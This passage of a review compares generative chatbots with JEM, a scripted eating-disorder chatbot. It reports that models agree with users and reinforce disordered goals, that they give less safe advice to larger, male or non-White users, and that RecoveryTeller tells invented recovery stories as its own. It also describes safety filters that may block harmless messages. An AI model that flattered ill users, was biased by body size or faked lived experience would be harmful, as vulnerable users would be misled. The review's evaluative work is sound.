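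Profiles that disclosed an eating disorder raised scores by 10 to 14 points. Most profiles disclosed one, so disclosure probably accounts for nearly all of the benefit of adding a profile. Scores fell in one category, narrow or stereotyped views of eating disorders. The models became more careful with advice but often did not challenge a user's mistaken beliefs about the illness.

Body size affected the safety of replies the most. Users with a low BMI got safer replies than users with a high BMI, by about 15 points with Gemma and GLM and 25 points with Qwen. Women got safer replies than men, and White users got safer replies than Black or Asian users, but these gaps were generally below five points.

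Wang and colleagues think the models may rely on the stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin, White women, which fits the direction of every gap. Some of the body-size gap may have a better reason, since losing more weight is an immediate physical danger for someone who is already very thin. But larger people can also be seriously ill, and all the questions came from the same forum, so extra caution for thin users doesn't justify risky advice to everyone else.

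The profiles could also contradict the questions, because some posts mentioned the writer's height, weight or gender. A model that received two different body sizes might have used only one, which would make the comparison less clear.

A clinician checked replies to 30 of the questions and agreed with 74% of Claude's ratings. Claude rated the risk lower than the clinician did in 18% of cases and higher in 7%, so the models may be less safe than their scores suggest. However, the clinician saw only the replies, while Claude also saw the questions, so their ratings are not fully comparable.

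The check covered only replies to questions without a profile, so it cannot show whether Claude judged the same advice differently for thin and larger users. If Claude's judgments reflect the stereotype, it may have judged replies to thin users more strictly, and the true body-size gap would be larger than the measured one. The opposite bias would make the measured gap too large.

These models are much closer to current ones than those in Pucci and colleagues' test, though newer versions of GLM and Qwen already exist. They tried to help nearly everyone (only 0.04% of replies were flat refusals), so the quality of their advice matters more than how often they refuse.

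### Commercial chatbots and longer conversations

Both tests assessed single replies, and neither covered ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as the public uses them. The company mpathic tested six major models in longer conversations written by clinicians. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models handled explicit suicide risk fairly well but did worse on eating disorders, where they missed subtle signs framed as discipline, fitness or healthy eating.

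Danielle Schlosser, a psychologist and co-founder of mpathic, told Axios that chatbots' advice tends to get worse as a conversation goes on and that models tend to agree with the user. Agreement is a particular problem with eating disorders because it can mean helping someone pursue the goal that is making them ill. According to GeekWire, the models generally avoided harmful replies but fell short of what a clinician would consider adequate.

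The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer ones. AI companies pay mpathic to improve their models' behaviour, so mpathic has a reason to avoid embarrassing its clients, but also a reason to find problems they might pay it to fix.

Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues' (2025) *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* is more limited by the age of the chatbots it tested, although its invented users, aged 10 to 15, overlap in age with JEM's youngest users. The researchers ran ten scripted conversations on ChatGPT 3.5 and an early version of Claude between December 2023 and January 2024. The chatbots discouraged drastic dieting and told the users to talk to a trusted adult or a health professional. But they rarely asked for more information, often presented weight control as healthy living, and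 did not direct anyone to a regulated source such as the National Health Service. JEM doesn't ask much either, but it gives specific places to go for help. Current chatbots may do so too, but this test is too old to show whether they do.

### Where generative chatbots do well

Generative chatbots seem to do much better when asked for facts. *A Comparative Evaluation of Three Large Language Models for Parent‐Centered Questions* tested ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on 20 common questions from parents of adolescents with anorexia. According to Linardon's review, accuracy was between 88% and 92%, and ChatGPT made three factual errors, Gemini five and DeepSeek seven. The replies also left out some clinically important points. Parents are among the people JEM is for, and some of those in the 2020 focus groups wanted to type a particular question and get an answer, which ChatGPT can provide more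 reliably than a menu can.

Linardon also describes a chatbot built specifically to help parents with family-based therapy, in which parents take charge of a child's meals. Raters judged 92% of its replies to 477 invented questions clinically appropriate, leaving about 38 that they did not.

Generative models may also recognize an eating disorder better than many professionals. Linardon and a colleague gave ChatGPT-5.4 descriptions of a person with a restrictive eating disorder that differed only in the person's weight. The model identified an eating disorder in 90% to 100% of its answers, compared with 16% to 47% of clinicians' answers in earlier research. Claude and Gemini models gave similar results.

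This seems to conflict with the large body-size gap that Wang and colleagues found, but the two studies used different models and different tasks. In Linardon's test, the models were given a set of symptoms and asked what was wrong. A forum user asks for a tip, so the chatbot has to detect the illness without being asked to look for it. A model may be able to identify an eating disorder at any weight when asked, but still give diet advice to a larger person.

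Vuraloğlu, Malas and Malas (2026), in *Exploring Chatgpt as a digital social support tool for bulimia nervosa*, looked at support as well as facts. In July 2025 they gave GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, 32 short messages in Turkish based on a bulimia questionnaire. A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist scored each reply from 1 to 5 on four kinds of support:

| Kind of support | Average score |
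|---|---|
| Information and advice | 5.00 |
| Feedback that helps people assess themselves | 4.31 |
| Empathy and compassion | 4.28 |
| Practical help, such as access to services | 1.97 |

The low score for practical help is unsurprising, since a chatbot cannot book an appointment or sit with someone after a meal. The perfect score for information is less convincing. Two raters gave the maximum to all 32 replies, which suggests that top marks were too easy to get for the scale to distinguish good answers from excellent ones. The raters scored support and did not separately rate whether a reply could do harm.

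In the example message that Vuraloğlu and colleagues publish, the user starts by disclosing their bulimia. Wang and colleagues found that this kind of disclosure makes replies safer, so the bulimia test probably shows ChatGPT under favourable conditions. Someone who asks about dieting without mentioning their bingeing might get a less safe answer.

The two research groups might score the same reply differently. ChatGPT answered the example message with a simple meal plan and advice not to skip meals, which the raters counted as practical help. Regular eating is a standard part of treatment for bulimia, so the advice could be useful. But the reply mentions foods and mealtimes throughout, and much of it would count as food noise under Pucci and colleagues' word lists. Neither scoring method measures whether such a plan helps, which depends on who reads it.

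*Generative AI for eating disorders* compared replies from humans and four AI models to 3,634 real posts from Reddit communities. Linardon's summary lists several possible harms in the AI replies, including reinforcement of disordered behaviour, weight bias and insensitivity to emotion. The posts were public and the models only imitated peer support, so nobody in distress received the AI replies.

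### A chatbot that pretends to have recovered

Choi, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Collective Voice*, studied real users of RecoveryTeller, a generative chatbot they built to play someone who has recovered from an eating disorder. It opens with a short first-person story about a setback, then offers support that follows from the story. A language model instructed to speak as a recovered peer makes up the stories, so they are not those of real people, despite the paper's title.

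The chatbot can also tailor its replies to a user's personal warning signs and preferred coping strategies, which JEM cannot do. Each user writes these down before starting. When a message contains one of the signs, the software finds the matching strategy and the model includes it in the reply.

Twenty-six people with eating disorders used RecoveryTeller, a chatbot with a recovery story, for ten days and a similar chatbot without one for another ten. They felt more emotionally supported by RecoveryTeller, but feeling understood did not always make them trust its advice. They trusted advice that was specific and practical, and many thought the two chatbots would work best together.

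This is encouraging evidence that people who are ill can value a generative chatbot across more than one conversation. But both chatbots were generative, so the study cannot show whether either is better than a scripted one, and people can feel supported without recovering. Offering hope through a recovery that never happened is also troubling. Real peers can show that recovery is possible because they have recovered. Sharp's view that a chatbot should not pretend to have feelings would rule out RecoveryTeller's central feature. JEM's makers could get some of the same benefit by including short, true accounts from people who have recovered, with their permission.

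### Generated conversation inside scripted rules

Sharp and colleagues acknowledge that people often find scripted chatbots less flexible than generative ones. They suggest that a future JEM could be a hybrid, with fixed safety rules limiting what its generative part can do, but they do not set out a design.

A 15-year-old might type, "My mum keeps telling me to lose weight and I don't know what to say to her." Fixed rules first check the message for signs of danger. If they find any, she gets the crisis contacts and the language model writes nothing. If the message closely matches an existing script, she gets that script. Otherwise, the model drafts a reply from passages that clinicians have approved, and a final check screens the draft before it is sent. If the draft fails, she gets JEM's usual stock reply.

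She might then get a few sentences about how to answer her mother, which JEM probably cannot give her now. In a more cautious version, the model would only choose from approved passages. Its replies would be less personal, but clinicians would still have checked every word.

The final check is the weak point. Reddy and Reddy (2025), in *Preventing Another Tessa*, built a prototype of such filters and tested it on 100 invented messages, half seeking unsafe diet content and half harmless. They used a very small version of Gemma 2 both to write replies and to judge them.

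| Safeguard | Unsafe messages blocked, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Strict instructions to the model | 11 |
| List of banned words and patterns | 26 |
| Model checks the message before replying | 47 or 50 |
| Model checks the draft reply | 50 |
| Model writes and checks the reply in one step | 50 |

The fourth row has two figures because Reddy and Reddy give 47 in their text and 50 in their table. The discrepancy doesn't affect the main result, which is that checking what a model had written was far more effective than telling it to be careful. The one-step version took only about 20% longer than using no safeguard, so the extra time is not a good reason to leave one out.

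But Reddy and Reddy do not report how many of the 50 harmless messages each filter blocked, although they recorded this number. A filter that blocked everything would also score 50 out of 50. Blocking harmless messages would be a serious problem for an eating disorder chatbot, because its users have to mention food and weight to explain what is wrong. The prototype's list of banned phrases includes "lose weight", so it would block the 15-year-old's message about her mother.

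The test was also fairly easy, because most of the unsafe messages were clear-cut. Both mpathic and Wang and colleagues found that models struggle with hints. A filter could miss about 6% of similar messages and still get a perfect score on 50. Reddy and Reddy conclude that a simple safeguard could have prevented Tessa's failure. It might well have stopped explicit diet tips like those Tessa's users reported, but there is little evidence that it would protect someone who never says she is ill.

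### Why the results are hard to compare with JEM's

No published study seems to directly compare a scripted chatbot with a generative one on eating disorder questions. *It Listens Better Than My Therapist* (2025) cites early research suggesting that generative chatbots may reduce distress more than rule-based ones in some situations, but that research was not about eating disorders. The trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot, compared it with a waiting list.

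The existing studies also measure different things. Most tests of generative chatbots score replies to prepared messages and don't measure what readers would do after seeing them. JEM's survey collected users' opinions, and nobody scored JEM's replies, so the survey results cannot be compared with ChatGPT's 5 out of 5 for information or Qwen's safety score of 67.7%.

Even running JEM through the same tests would give odd results. Pucci and colleagues' method would probably count JEM's stock reply as a refusal, and their clinician judged every refusal safe, so JEM could score very well on safety without helping anyone. Wang and colleagues leave flat refusals out of their safety score, so many of JEM's replies might not count.

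A fair test would score harm and usefulness separately. Researchers could send the same messages to JEM and to the current version of ChatGPT, including some that show open signs of illness and some that only hint at it. JEM would probably cause less harm but leave more questions unanswered. The limits imposed by its buttons would be hard to justify unless JEM proved considerably safer than ChatGPT.
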